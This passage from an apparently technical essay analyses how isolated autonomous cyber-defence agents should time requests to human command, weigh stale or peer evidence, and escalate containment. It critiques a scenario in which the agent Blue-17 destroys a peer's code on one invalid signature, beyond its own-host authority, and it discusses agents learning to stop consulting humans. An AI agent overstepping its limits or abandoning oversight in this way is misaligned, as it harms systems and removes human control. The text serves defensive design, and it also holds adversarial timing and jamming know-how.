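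*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a comparable division of labour for robots, in which automatic local protection handles fast physical hazards and people handle ambiguous or high-consequence decisions when time allows. It also advises that a handover should state how much time remains to respond. A defensive agent can do this by stating in its request what step it intends to take and when. A command node responsible for 200 agents could then answer the most urgent requests first.

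Waiting can still be harmful after containment. The figure of 0.2 has to include the harm done by containing a program that turns out to be harmless, and for a braking controller on a moving vehicle, that could make waiting far more harmful. Containment can also fail partway through, for instance because the suspended program starts again. The harm from waiting then jumps, and the agent should recalculate its timeout immediately. Containment may also make the answer less valuable, because the agent has already made the most urgent decision. The effect is modest in this example. Even if the gain falls from 20 units to 5, the timeout in the 80% case is 4.6 seconds, still longer than without containment.

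If the authority table allows a containment action and the evidence supports it, the agent should contain the program first and ask afterwards. The evidence against the program affects which containment action the agent chooses, but not this order. In Scerri and colleagues' notation, Blue-17 would follow something like DC(6)A.

### Errors in the inputs

The agent will never know these inputs precisely, but errors in the gain and the loss from waiting have a limited effect on the best timeout because the formula takes a logarithm. In the 80% case, if the gain is 40 units instead of 20, the best timeout rises from 3.6 seconds to 4.3. If the loss from waiting is 4 units per second, the best timeout falls from 3.6 seconds to 2.8.

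The reply rate is more troublesome. The table below gives the best timeout for slower replies over a live link, assuming an 80% starting probability and no containment.

| Average reply time on a live link | Best timeout |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.6 s |
| 2 s | 5.5 s |
| 5 s | 6.9 s |
| 8 s or more | 0 s |

As the node gets slower, the agent should at first wait longer for it and then, suddenly, not wait at all. Scerri and colleagues saw a similar drop in their planner. As they increased the user's average response time, the number of situations in which their agent, Friday, asked the user stayed fairly flat, fell quickly over a narrow range and then levelled off. Small errors hardly mattered at the parameters of their office system, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. A designer should check how close the agent's parameters are to such a drop.

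Reply times are therefore worth measuring. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take, how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and then to take competent control, and what the agent does during the delay. It also warns that human approval can become a formality, and that its effectiveness depends on workload and familiarity. An operator who approves every request within a second has a high reply rate, but the answers add nothing to the agent's own judgement, so there is no gain from even a short wait.

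The agent can also misjudge the probability that the link is live. If it believes 80% when the true probability is 20%, it waits 3.6 seconds and loses 2.9 units compared with the best timeout. If it believes 20% when the true probability is 80%, it loses 4.9 units, because it often gives up just before a valuable answer arrives. If the agent has contained the malware first, these losses fall to 0.3 and 0.5 units. The agent then no longer needs a very accurate estimate of the link, which is perhaps a better argument for containing first than the extra waiting time.

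Asking also risks exposure. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future loss under each controller, including the penalty for switching between them. A defensive agent can make the same kind of comparison before it sends anything. With a 20% chance of a live link and no containment, asking is worth 0.7 units, so an exposure risk of 1 unit rules it out. After containment, asking is worth 3.3 units, which outweighs that risk.

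An agent that learns from experience may stop sending requests to the command node. De Lucia and colleagues warn that it would be undesirable for Blue-17 to learn that such requests are "generally fruitless and should not be attempted". The stopping rule could cause this, because each unanswered request lowers the agent's estimate of the probability that the link works, and once the starting probability falls below 10%, the best timeout is zero. If the agent then stops sending requests, it gets no replies that could correct the estimate, even after the jamming has ended.

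The designer can prevent this by having the agent decide separately whether to ask and whether to wait. Unless the agent is under radio silence or the risk of exposure is too high, it can send its request and proceed at once, then use any answer that arrives in time to affect a later step. The designer can also set a minimum for the starting probability, so that a long run of failures never reduces the timeout to zero.

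### An adversary who knows the timeout

An adversary may learn the timeout by capturing a device or watching how agents behave. If an agent waits 3.6 seconds before acting, malware that needs only 3 seconds will finish unopposed. Containing the malware before waiting for an answer removes most of this advantage, provided the agent detects the malware in time.

An adversary that knows the timeout can also jam the link less. To keep the node's advice about a piece of bait from reaching the agent, it only has to block the link for 3.6 seconds after each request. Short bursts also expose the jammer for less time.

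The agent can make this harder by drawing each timeout at random. In the 80% case, any timeout between 2.8 and 5 seconds gives a result within 0.3 units of the best, 12.6, so drawing from that range worsens the result very little. The jammer must then transmit for 5 seconds to be sure of success. However, random timeouts make the agent harder to test and its decisions harder to reconstruct, so it should record each timeout it draws.

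An adversary can instead make the agent wait too long by letting the node's heartbeats through but blocking its answers. The agent becomes more confident that the link is live, and at 99% confidence its timeout grows to 6.8 seconds. Malware that triggers a new question every few seconds could then keep it waiting almost continuously. A captured node could do the same by repeatedly sending signed messages that ask the agent to stand by. The agent's total waiting time in any one incident should therefore be limited, and the node should be able to extend that limit only once or twice.

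The adversary can also slow down the node itself. Scerri and colleagues note that a person given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. An adversary that plants bait on 50 vehicles could cause their agents to send 49 pointless questions along with one serious one, delaying the answer to the serious one. Agents can reduce the load by asking only when the answer could change what they do next.

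Choosing the timeout carefully does not help against an adversary that can jam the link for an hour, because the jamming will outlast any sensible timeout. The agent's main protection then is that its authority stays fixed, so little changes when the wait ends.

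## Judging old information, partial information and reports from peers

When the wait ends without an answer, the agent must rely on the information it already has. Kott and colleagues assume that an agent rarely knows the state of its surroundings fully or accurately and must infer the rest. An isolated agent holds four kinds of information, which tend to be unreliable in different ways.

| Information | Example | How it goes wrong |
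|---|---|---|
| Current observations | A configuration file has just changed | Incomplete; malware can falsify them |
| Remembered facts | Network map, list of approved software, keys | The world changes after the agent stores them |
| Standing orders | Authority table, radio-silence schedule | Genuine, but written for a situation that has passed |
| Peers' reports | A neighbour has seen the same program | Late, mistaken, repeated or deliberately false |

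The agent's own observations are usually its best evidence. But Kott and colleagues warn that an agent can hardly read a sensor without making system calls, which malware may intercept. The malware could then detect the agent or feed it false readings. An agent outside the operating system, such as Blue-17, avoids much of this problem, but De Lucia and colleagues point out that intrusion detectors still miss malware inside encrypted traffic.

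An agent should check whether a standing order still applies, even if the order is authentic. An order to keep the radio running at all costs during a river crossing is still authentic the next day, when the vehicle is parked. Each order should state when it applies, because an isolated agent can't ask its command node.

### How old is too old

Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define the age of what a receiver knows as

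age = t − u(t),

where t is the current time and u(t) is the timestamp on the freshest update it has received. If a network map with a 12:00 timestamp arrives at 12:10, its age at 12:30 is 30 minutes, not 20. Age rises by one second every second until a newer update arrives, then drops to the age of that update. For an isolated agent it only rises.

When a sender transmits updates too often over a low-bandwidth link, they queue and are old by the time they arrive. Yates and colleagues explain that sending less often can sometimes keep the receiver's information fresher. A command node with a few seconds of working radio should therefore send its latest map first and drop the earlier versions.

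Age alone doesn't tell the agent whether a fact is still true, which also depends on how often the fact changes. *Information Freshness in Cache Updating Systems* (2020) makes this point about stored files: if the original rarely changes, an old copy may still be current. It models changes as arriving at exponentially distributed intervals, which means that a change is equally likely in any minute, however long ago the last one was. If a fact changes at an average rate m, the probability that it has not changed by age d is then

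P(unchanged) = exp(−m × d).

A map that changes every six hours on average has m = 1/6 per hour. The probability that it has not changed falls below 90% after 0.63 hours, or about 38 minutes. The intervals in this table are illustrative.

| Fact | Average time between changes | Below 90% after | Below 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which peers are in radio range | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 7 minutes |
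| Network map | 6 hours | 38 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| Maintenance schedule | 1 week | 18 hours | 4.9 days |
| List of approved software | 30 days | 3.2 days | 21 days |
| Peers' keys | 1 year | 38 days | 253 days |

The right cut-off depends on the action. A 90% chance that the map is still correct may be good enough for redirecting traffic to a decoy. If deletion requires 99%, the map is usable for only 3.6 minutes, so in practice an isolated agent can't delete anything based on its map. When an action relies on several facts, their rates of change add up, and the fastest-changing fact contributes most to the total. An action that relies on the map, the schedule and the software list together falls below 90% after 36 minutes, only slightly sooner than one that relies on the map alone.

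It also helps to date each entry separately. If the map lists 60 devices and each changes independently every 15 days on average, something on the map changes about every six hours, but any one entry stays at least 90% likely to be current for 38 hours. The chance that every entry is current falls to 90% after only 38 minutes, and an agent that discards the whole map at that point loses a lot of good information.

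The rule is cautious in one respect, since a fact can change and then change back, but it is too generous in others. If a convoy reorganises its network at 06:00, a map from 05:55 is useless at 06:05, whatever the average rate. An adversary who cuts the link probably intends to change something while the agent can't hear about it, so a designer should estimate m from exercises against an active opponent rather than from peacetime logs.

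### Recent but wrong

A recent update can also be out of date. Suppose the command node reports at 12:00 that a neighbouring host is clean, and malware infects the host at 12:01. At 12:05 the report is five minutes old and has been wrong for four minutes. A three-week-old list of approved software, however, may still be accurate.

Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, propose a measure for this. They object to plain age because it keeps rising even while the receiver's information is correct. Simply counting errors is no better, because it gives the same penalty to a monitor that has missed an overheating machine for a minute as to one that has missed it for an hour. In its simplest form, their measure is

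age of incorrect information = t − V(t) if the information is wrong, and 0 if it is right,

where V(t) is the last time it was right. In the example, the report on the host scores four minutes and the software list scores zero.

*Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) also tracks how long each spell of error lasts, which it considers especially important for systems that act on what they know. A defensive agent is such a system. It can't calculate the measure for itself, because it would need to know the truth, but its designer can estimate the average. If changes arrive at rate m and never reverse, the expected value at age d is

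d − (1 − exp(−m × d)) / m.

For the six-hour map, the expected time in error is about 2 minutes at an age of 38 minutes, 2.2 hours at six hours and 6.8 hours at twelve. It roughly triples when the age doubles from six hours to twelve, so the damage to the agent's knowledge grows faster than the length of the isolation.

### Seeing only one host

The planner in Electric Elves used a Markov decision process, which assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. The agent sees only observations, such as a log entry, that are more likely in some states than in others. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation:

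new belief in a state ∝ probability of the observation in that state × predicted probability of the state.

It then chooses actions according to the belief. Kott and colleagues drew heavily on this model when they sketched how their agent might learn.

In the NATO group's vehicle example, an agent correctly treats a configuration change outside the maintenance period as a sign of attack. Suppose the agent has instead been isolated for 37 hours, during which the maintenance period has moved. A technician working through another host makes an authorised change. The agent sees the file change, but not the technician's login on the other host or the new schedule at the command node.

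Suppose that each hour there is a 0.1% chance of a malicious change at an unscheduled time and a 2% chance of an authorised change. With a current schedule, only one authorised change in 200 falls outside it, or 0.01% per hour, so an unscheduled change has a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, probability of being malicious. After 37 hours without an update, a schedule that changes weekly has a 20% chance of being out of date. If authorised changes look unscheduled whenever the schedule is out of date, the chance of one that looks unscheduled rises to about 0.4% per hour, and the probability that an unscheduled change is malicious falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. An agent that ignores the age of its schedule will still estimate 91%, and four out of five changes it flags as attacks on this basis will be authorised.

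In a POMDP, an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides. The agent could ask the crew whether a technician is at work. If they would say yes for 90% of authorised changes and 5% of attacks, a "yes" lowers the probability of an attack from 20% to 1.4%, and a "no" raises it to 70%. The 5% may be too low, since the malware in the NATO example arrived on maintenance equipment. A small device probably can't solve a large POMDP, but it can track a few probabilities like this one and look up the best response in a precomputed table.

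### The same evidence counted twice

Reports from peers are valuable because peers can see what the agent can't. Kott and Stump (2019) warn in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that reports from other devices may contain honest mistakes or deception planted by malware. Reports can also mislead even when every peer is honest and competent.

Suppose Blue-17 estimates a 10% chance that a program is malicious, or odds of 1 to 9. A detector alert multiplies the odds by 9, raising the probability to 50%. Blue-17 sends this estimate to Blue-19 and Blue-23, which both adopt it and report back that the program is suspicious. If Blue-17 treats each reply as a fresh alert, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or 98.8%, although neither agent has observed anything new.

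Researchers who work on combining sensor data call this "rumor propagation" or data incest. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes an exact remedy, in which the agents take account of the information they already share. For two agents and a yes-or-no question, it amounts to

combined odds = odds of A × odds of B / odds from shared information.

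Here all three terms are 1, so the probability stays at 50%. The difficulty is that each agent must be able to trace every piece of information back through all earlier exchanges to its source.

Peers can also make the same mistake without communicating. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists reuse of the same map or prior belief among the causes of correlated data, and warns that treating such data as independent leads to overconfidence. If the command node sent all three agents the same faulty list of approved software, all three will flag the same harmless program, and their agreement will show only that they have the same list.

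The textbook advises robots to exchange what was new in each measurement rather than their full conclusions, and to combine information conservatively when they can't establish how much of it overlaps. A defensive agent can do much the same. Its reports should give the raw observation, the host, the time, the detector and a unique number, so that the receiver can discard repeats. Where several reports may share an origin, the receiver should count only the strongest. This will sometimes undervalue independent evidence, but that seems better than counting the same evidence twice when nobody can recall the agent.

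### Three agents and one traitor

The problem is harder when a peer lies. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how a group can agree on a plan when some members are traitors. They required that all loyal members follow the same order and that, if the member giving the order is loyal, all loyal members follow the order it gave.

Three members can't meet these conditions if one is a traitor and their messages are unsigned. Suppose Blue-23 proposes a joint action to Blue-17 and Blue-19, which then compare what they heard. Blue-17 hears "isolate the device" from Blue-23, but Blue-19 claims to have heard "leave it alone". Either Blue-19 is lying, or Blue-23 is the traitor and told them different things. Blue-17 can't tell which, because it receives the same messages in both cases. It must obey Blue-23 if Blue-23 is honest, so it has to isolate the device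 in both. By the same reasoning, an honest Blue-19 that heard "leave it alone" has to leave it alone. So if Blue-23 is the traitor, the two honest agents act differently.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. With four agents, the three that receive the order tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one of the three lies, the two honest reports outvote the false one. If the agent giving the order lies, the other three still have the same set of reports, so they make the same choice. Coping with two traitors takes seven agents. The vehicle in the NATO design has six main systems, so with one agent on each it could tolerate only one traitor.

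Even this is optimistic on a contested network. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact, and that the receiver knows who sent it and can detect a missing message. Jamming violates the first assumption. Settling for approximate agreement does not help, because agreeing to attack within ten minutes of each other requires just as many loyal generals.

The bound matters when a group must agree on a single action, for instance when it votes on isolating a member. It doesn't apply to Blue-17's request for advice about its own host, because Blue-17 can contain a suspect program there whether or not the others agree.

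Signed messages make the problem solvable for any number of traitors, provided that nobody can forge a loyal member's signature and anyone can check it. Members forward the signed orders they receive, so Blue-19 can no longer misreport what Blue-23 said. In the signed version of *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a lieutenant who holds two conflicting orders signed by the commander knows that the commander is the traitor.

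Malware that controls a peer can usually sign reports with the peer's key, just as the captors of a command node can sign with the node's key. A signature also may not identify the sender. In one scheme that Kott and colleagues suggest for small devices, each device carries a random selection of keys from a common pool, so several devices can hold the same key. Kott and colleagues also recommend remote attestation, in which a security chip provides evidence about the software on a device. Today's chips measure the software only when the device starts, so malware that arrives later can pass the check.

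### What an invalid signature proves

Blue-17 does have signatures to rely on, but it reads too much into a bad one. When Blue-23's late reply fails the check, De Lucia and colleagues write that Blue-17 concludes that its peer "may be compromised". One step later they treat the compromise as a discovery, although no new evidence has arrived. A signature can fail for several reasons that don't involve malware on Blue-23:

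- Jamming or noise damaged the message on the way.
- Blue-23 has a new key, and Blue-17 still holds the old one.
- The two clocks disagree, so a valid key looks expired.
- The agents run different software versions, which format messages differently before signing.
- Someone else sent the message in Blue-23's name.

The last is an attack, but Blue-23 is its victim. An impostor without Blue-23's key would produce an invalid signature like the one Blue-17 saw, while malware on Blue-23 could probably produce a valid one.

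Suppose Blue-17 initially gives Blue-23 a 5% chance of being compromised. If a compromised peer sends a badly signed message 10% of the time, and a healthy one appears to do so 5% of the time because of jamming and forgery, a bad signature raises the probability to only 9.5%. To reach 98%, Blue-17 would have to assume that a compromised peer always fails the signature check and a healthy one fails it once in a thousand times. That assumption might be reasonable on a quiet office network, but hardly on one subject to jamming and forgery.

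Blue-17 also had no need to hurry, because it had already contained Red-35. It could have discarded the message, asked Blue-23 to sign a fresh random number, and asked Blue-19 whether it was having the same trouble. Repeated failures over a clean link would be much stronger evidence than a single failure over a jammed one.

Neutralising Blue-23 also seems to conflict with the NATO group's own-host rule for destructive actions. The software managing Blue-23's container on the other device accepted the copy, but De Lucia and colleagues mention consent only for that step, and Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code before sending the copy. Blue-17 could have protected itself within the rule by refusing Blue-23's messages on its own host.

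The request looks even worse to Blue-23, because it comes from the only device in the scenario known to contain malware. Blue-17 runs outside the infected operating system and may well be clean, but its neighbours have no proof of that. If Blue-23 followed the same rule, one damaged message in each direction would be enough to make two healthy agents destroy each other.

To guard against uncontrolled copying, De Lucia and colleagues suggest that a certain number of devices should approve a transfer, and that a copy should delete itself if it finds it has left its intended network. Both suggestions are sensible, but an isolated agent may not be able to reach enough devices for approval, and a copy with an old network map may misjudge whether it has left the network.

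### Welchia

The history of self-copying defenders is discouraging. In August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Another worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, followed it through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It looked for its next host by sending pings, short messages used to check whether a machine is there.

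The pings did much of the damage. On Abilene, a network linking American universities, they helped push this kind of traffic to regular peaks of about 450,000 packets a second, and Pearson (2003), in *ICMP on Abilene*, reported that the scanning was also destabilising some local routers. A Symantec executive told Internet News, in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, that the worm was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, which it was supposed to do for them. The worm also exploited a second flaw that it left unpatched on Windows 2000 servers, according to a notice that Segal (2003) passed on to network operators.

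The US Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software. Welchia still got in and nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). A Navy officer described it as a sort of inadvertent denial-of-service attack. The Navy was itself days away from installing the patch, which it was testing first because earlier patches had caused problems. Weaver (2003) called the episode the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms, citing a press report that three-quarters of the network was unusable.

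Welchia differed greatly from Blue-17. Nobody had authorised it, and it scanned for strangers' machines, while Blue-17 copies itself to one known neighbour. Kott and Stump go further and argue that most of the usual concerns about good viruses are irrelevant in military environments. That is hard to accept because one of Welchia's best-known victims was a military network with far more bandwidth than a battlefield radio. If an agent's package is 20 megabytes and the radio carries one megabit a second, a single copy occupies the whole link for 160 seconds. A defender that restarts machines as Welchia did could also shut down a moving vehicle's navigation.

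### Groups cut off from each other

Jamming can also split a force into groups whose members can reach one another but not the other group. Kott and colleagues see a strength of the distributed design in separated agents' ability to keep protecting their part of the system, but these agents can also undo each other's work. Separated groups can't warn each other about threats, and even agents in contact may disagree. In one of the NATO group's examples, an agent warns a neighbour about a malicious service that both are running, and the neighbour may stop the service, finish its current work first, ask for something in return or ignore the warning.

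Suppose the front half of a convoy replaces the keys its agents share because it suspects that the enemy has captured a device. The rear half does not know this and keeps using the old keys. When the two halves meet again, each finds the other's signatures invalid. If all the agents reason as Blue-17 did, the two halves will attack each other. An isolated group should therefore be able to stop trusting a key but not to issue new ones, even though its communication will be weaker until the command node can replace the key.

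Agents can still conflict when each acts only on its own host. For example, a drone might receive position corrections from two ground stations, one with each half of the convoy. If the agents on both stations notice the same suspicious update, each might disconnect its own station, assuming that the other will keep transmitting. The drone would then lose both sets of corrections, although each agent's step was reversible and would have been reasonable if the other had not done the same.

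Database designers often handle split networks by letting only a group with more than half the members change anything shared. If nine agents were split five and four, the five could act. But an adversary who split them into three groups of three would stop all of them, and waiting for a majority makes little sense when containment is urgent.

A simpler rule for the drone, set before the mission, is that the first station stays connected during isolation and only the second may disconnect itself. The agents can follow this rule without exchanging messages. If the first station is infected, the drone may receive false corrections, so the station that stays connected should be the one the commander has more reason to trust.

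## Matching the strength of the action to the evidence

An isolated agent estimates how likely its host is to be compromised, then has to decide how strong an action that estimate justifies. Designers can make most of this decision in advance by setting escalation thresholds, which are the probabilities of compromise above which the agent may move to a stronger action.

### The threshold for a single action

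Let p be the probability that the host is infected, B the loss that an action avoids if it is infected, and H the harm the action does if it is clean. The action is better than doing nothing when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, or

p / (1 − p) > H / B.

The left side is the odds of infection. Suppose quarantining a program avoids 60 units of loss on an infected host and does 40 units of harm on a clean one. Quarantine is then better than doing nothing once the odds exceed 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. An agent can therefore be right to act against a program that is probably harmless, as long as a mistaken quarantine does less harm than a correct one prevents.

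Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, apply a similar rule to the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. They put the cost of isolating the network at $15 million, the expected annual loss at $92.58 million and the chance that an attack succeeds at 73.9%. The threshold for isolating the network is therefore 15 / (0.739 × 92.58), or 21.9%. In their model, one alert raises the probability of an attack from 2% to 37.9%, so the system isolates the network even though an attack is still less likely than not. The threshold looks too high on their own figures, because their loss estimate already includes the 73.9% chance of success. Counting that chance only once would lower the threshold to 16.2%.

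The weak point of any such rule is that somebody has to choose B and H. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* sets the harm of restricting a host's external access at half that of shutting the host down. That may be a fair guess for an office server, but a vehicle's radio host is almost useless without outside connections.

A threshold rule has good support. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions, a controller guarding a server does best to replace the server's software whenever the probability of compromise reaches a threshold. The threshold rises as the next scheduled replacement approaches, because acting early then gains less. Similarly, an agent that knows radio silence will end in ten minutes should require stronger evidence for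 a destructive step than one that expects it to last all day.

### What an alert is worth

Suppose that one host in 1,000 is infected, and a detector flags 99% of infected hosts and 0.1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 hosts, it flags 99 of the 100 infected ones and about 100 of the 99,900 clean ones. A flagged host therefore has only about a 50% chance of being infected, even though the detector is rarely wrong overall.

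An agent that overlooks how rare infections are commits the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers a small office system that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, even a detector that misses nothing can raise a false alarm on only about one harmless record in 100,000. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less than the false alarm rate. Cutting detection from 100% to 70% at the stricter false alarm rate lowers the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

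The base rate strongly affects what the agent should do. If one host in 100 is infected instead of one in 1,000, the same single alert means a 91% chance of infection, and if one in ten is infected, the chance is 99%. Axelsson remarks that an installation where intrusions made up 30% of activity would have a serious problem. The NATO group (Kott and colleagues) assumes a platform where at least one computer is compromised or under suspicion, so high base rates are plausible on a battlefield. Whoever sets the base rate before a mission partly decides how forcefully the agent will act, and should record the reasons for choosing it.

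A second alert multiplies the odds of infection by 990 again, raising the probability from 50% to 99.9%, but only if the two detectors make mistakes independently. The table is based on the assumption that the second detector still catches 99% of infections but sometimes repeats the first one's false alarm.

| Chance of repeating a false alarm | Probability of infection after two alerts |
|---|---|
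| 0.1% (independent) | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% |

Detectors often make the same mistakes because they use the same malware signatures, were trained on similar data, or react to the same unusual but legitimate behaviour, such as a bulk change by an administrator. *ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026), a framework for containing attacks that spread between parts of a network, assumes that alerts are independent once the attacker's position is known. This simplifies the calculation but can make the agent overconfident. A designer can check whether two detectors share mistakes by running them on recordings of clean hosts and counting how often the second repeats the first's false alarms.

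### Choosing among three actions

Usually the agent has several actions to choose from. The values below are illustrative.

| Action | Loss avoided if infected | Harm if clean | Better than nothing above | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect traffic to a decoy | 40 | 5 | 11% | 11% to 64% |
| Quarantine the program | 60 | 40 | 40% | 64% to 87% |
| Wipe the host | 100 | 300 | 75% | Above 87% |

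To find when a stronger action becomes the better choice, the designer compares the extra harm it would do with the extra loss it would avoid. Quarantining does 35 more units of harm than redirecting if the host is clean and avoids 20 more units of loss if it is infected. Quarantining is therefore better when the odds of infection exceed 35/20, or 1.75, which is a probability of 64%. Wiping is better than quarantining when the odds exceed 260/40, or 6.5, which is a probability of 87%.

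A common error would be to choose an action by the threshold at which it becomes better than doing nothing. At 76%, wiping improves on doing nothing by 4 units, but quarantining improves on it by 36.

With the probability at 50% after one alert, redirecting is worth 17.5 units and quarantining 10, while wiping loses 100. The agent should therefore redirect, as Blue-17 did when De Lucia and colleagues had it act on an uncertain detection. The authority table forbids an isolated agent to wipe a host, so above 87% it should quarantine the program and save its wipe request until contact returns.

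Kim and colleagues combine a mild and a drastic action in a similar way. Their system first blocks traffic out of suspicious parts of the network, and removes the blocks if later evidence no longer justifies them. It switches to eviction, which means reinstalling the computers in every part of the network, when it expects continued blocking to lead to greater losses. In their simulations, using both actions significantly reduced the defender's total losses. An isolated agent can copy the blocking and unblocking, but it cannot call the emergency response team needed for eviction.

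### Evidence that accumulates

Often the agent's evidence is not a single alert but a trickle of small observations. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for such cases in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations are if the host is infected than if it is clean. After each observation, the tester declares an infection if the ratio has reached an upper limit, declares the host clean if it has fallen to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching. The limits are approximately

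upper = (1 − β) / α and lower = β / (1 − α),

where α is the accepted chance of calling a clean host infected and β the accepted chance of missing an infection.

If a malicious program makes a suspicious connection in 60% of minutes and a harmless program does so in 20%, each minute with a connection multiplies the ratio by 3, and each quiet minute halves it. If α is 1% and β is 5%, the limits are 95 and about 0.05. The test takes about 12 minutes on average for a malicious program and about 10 for a harmless one, while an equally reliable test of fixed length would need about 20.

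The agent can combine this method with the action thresholds. After the first alert, it starts at even odds and redirects the program's traffic. If the next minute brings a suspicious connection, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%, and it quarantines the program. Three quiet minutes would instead lower the odds to 1 to 8, or 11%, where redirecting stops being worthwhile. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alert is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

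Waiting also does harm. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models an intrusion whose losses per step grow with the number of compromised servers, and treats the defender's problem as choosing when to stop watching and respond. Redirecting first reduces the losses from waiting.

Wald's method also suits long isolation, because however long the agent watches a harmless program, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 95 is at most 1 in 95. This guarantee requires the model of harmless behaviour to be right, and jamming can easily make it wrong. A legitimate updater that cannot reach its server may retry every minute, which looks much like malware trying to contact its controller, and each retry triples the ratio although it adds no new evidence. The designer should therefore measure harmless behaviour with the link down as well as up, and count repeated attempts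 to reach the same address only once.

### Whether silence is evidence of attack

Malware sometimes cuts a device's link to its command node, so a lost link can in principle be evidence of infection. How strong this evidence is depends on how often the link fails for other reasons.

On a quiet office network, a clean host might lose contact 1% of the time and an infected one 50%. Silence would then multiply the odds of infection by 50, raising a 50% probability of infection to 98%. On a battlefield where a jammer blocks the link 90% of the time, a host infected with malware that cuts the link half of the remaining time would lose contact 95% of the time. Silence would then multiply the odds of infection by only 1.06, raising a 50% probability to 51%.

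Hammar and Stadler treat silence as stronger evidence. In their system, a central controller assumes that any server that fails to report has crashed, and evicts it. Their test network lost only 0.05% of the packets sent between servers, so a missing report probably did mean that something was wrong with the server. On a jammed radio network, the same rule would evict healthy machines.

Even a modest weight on silence becomes dangerous if the agent applies it repeatedly. Suppose an enemy tends to jam when it attacks, so silence is twice as likely on an infected host as on a clean one. Blue-17 gets no timely answer from the command node, Blue-19 or Blue-23. If it treats these silences as three independent pieces of evidence, it multiplies the odds of infection by 8 and raises the probability from 50% to 89%, past the threshold for wiping. But one jammer explains all three silences, so the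 correct multiplier is at most 2, which gives 67%. Even that is too high if planners have already set a high base rate because they expected jamming and attacks together.

The safest rule is to give silence alone no weight. The agent loses little information this way on a contested network, and the enemy can no longer push it over a threshold by jamming. Silence on one host does deserve some weight if other hosts on the same vehicle still receive the command node's signals over their own radios. A jammer can't easily produce that pattern, though a broken radio can. If malware is four times as likely to produce it as a hardware fault or other innocent cause, a 50% probability that the program is malicious rises to 80%, and the agent should quarantine the program.

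### When the agent cannot ask

An agent that can't reach its command node can't pass a case to an analyst, but that doesn't make infection any more likely. *Agentic SABRE* (2026), a ransomware detector, automatically contains a program if the probability of ransomware is high and the uncertainty in that estimate is low. It passes the case to an analyst if the probability is moderately high or the uncertainty is large, and otherwise allows the program to run.

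An isolated agent has to decide the analyst's cases itself, and jamming must not make it more or less forceful. With the values above, it should redirect when the probability is over 11% and leave the other cases alone. The uncertainty score is still useful, because an estimate of 50% based on unfamiliar evidence is more likely to change, which favours actions the agent can undo.

An agent can still lose a lot of value when it can't ask the command node. A perfectly informed node would order a wipe if the host were infected and no action if it were clean. At a 50% chance of infection, that is worth 50 units on average, compared with 17.5 for redirecting. The 32.5-unit difference is a good reason to repair the link, but it doesn't make quarantining or wiping any better than before.

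*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets a robot's limit on uncertainty by weighing how bad an error would be against how bad deferring would be. When an error is 20 times as bad as deferring, the robot acts only if its uncertainty score is below 0.236. When errors do little harm, it always acts. The method assumes that deferring is always equally bad and that whatever the robot defers to never fails. Neither assumption holds on a jammed network, so a designer shouldn't reuse thresholds tuned for a connected system.

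Isolation can also change the values of H and B. A mistaken quarantine lasts longer when nobody can correct it. If its harm rises from 40 to 80, redirecting remains the best choice up to 79% instead of 64%. The designer can calculate the thresholds for the isolated case and always use them, so that jamming doesn't shift them.

### Two mistaken remediations

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that misidentified svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many of its services, as a virus. There was some reason to suspect the file, because malware often injects itself into that process (Krebs on Security, 2010). Computers running one version of Windows XP quarantined the file, then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

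The University of Michigan's health system and medical school lost about 8,000 of 25,000 computers before staff stopped the update remotely (Reed, 2010, *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*). About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery (Deccan Herald, *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*). McAfee said the error affected less than 0.5 per cent of its business customers. Some outsiders guessed that it affected up to 300,000 machines (IEEE Spectrum, *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*).

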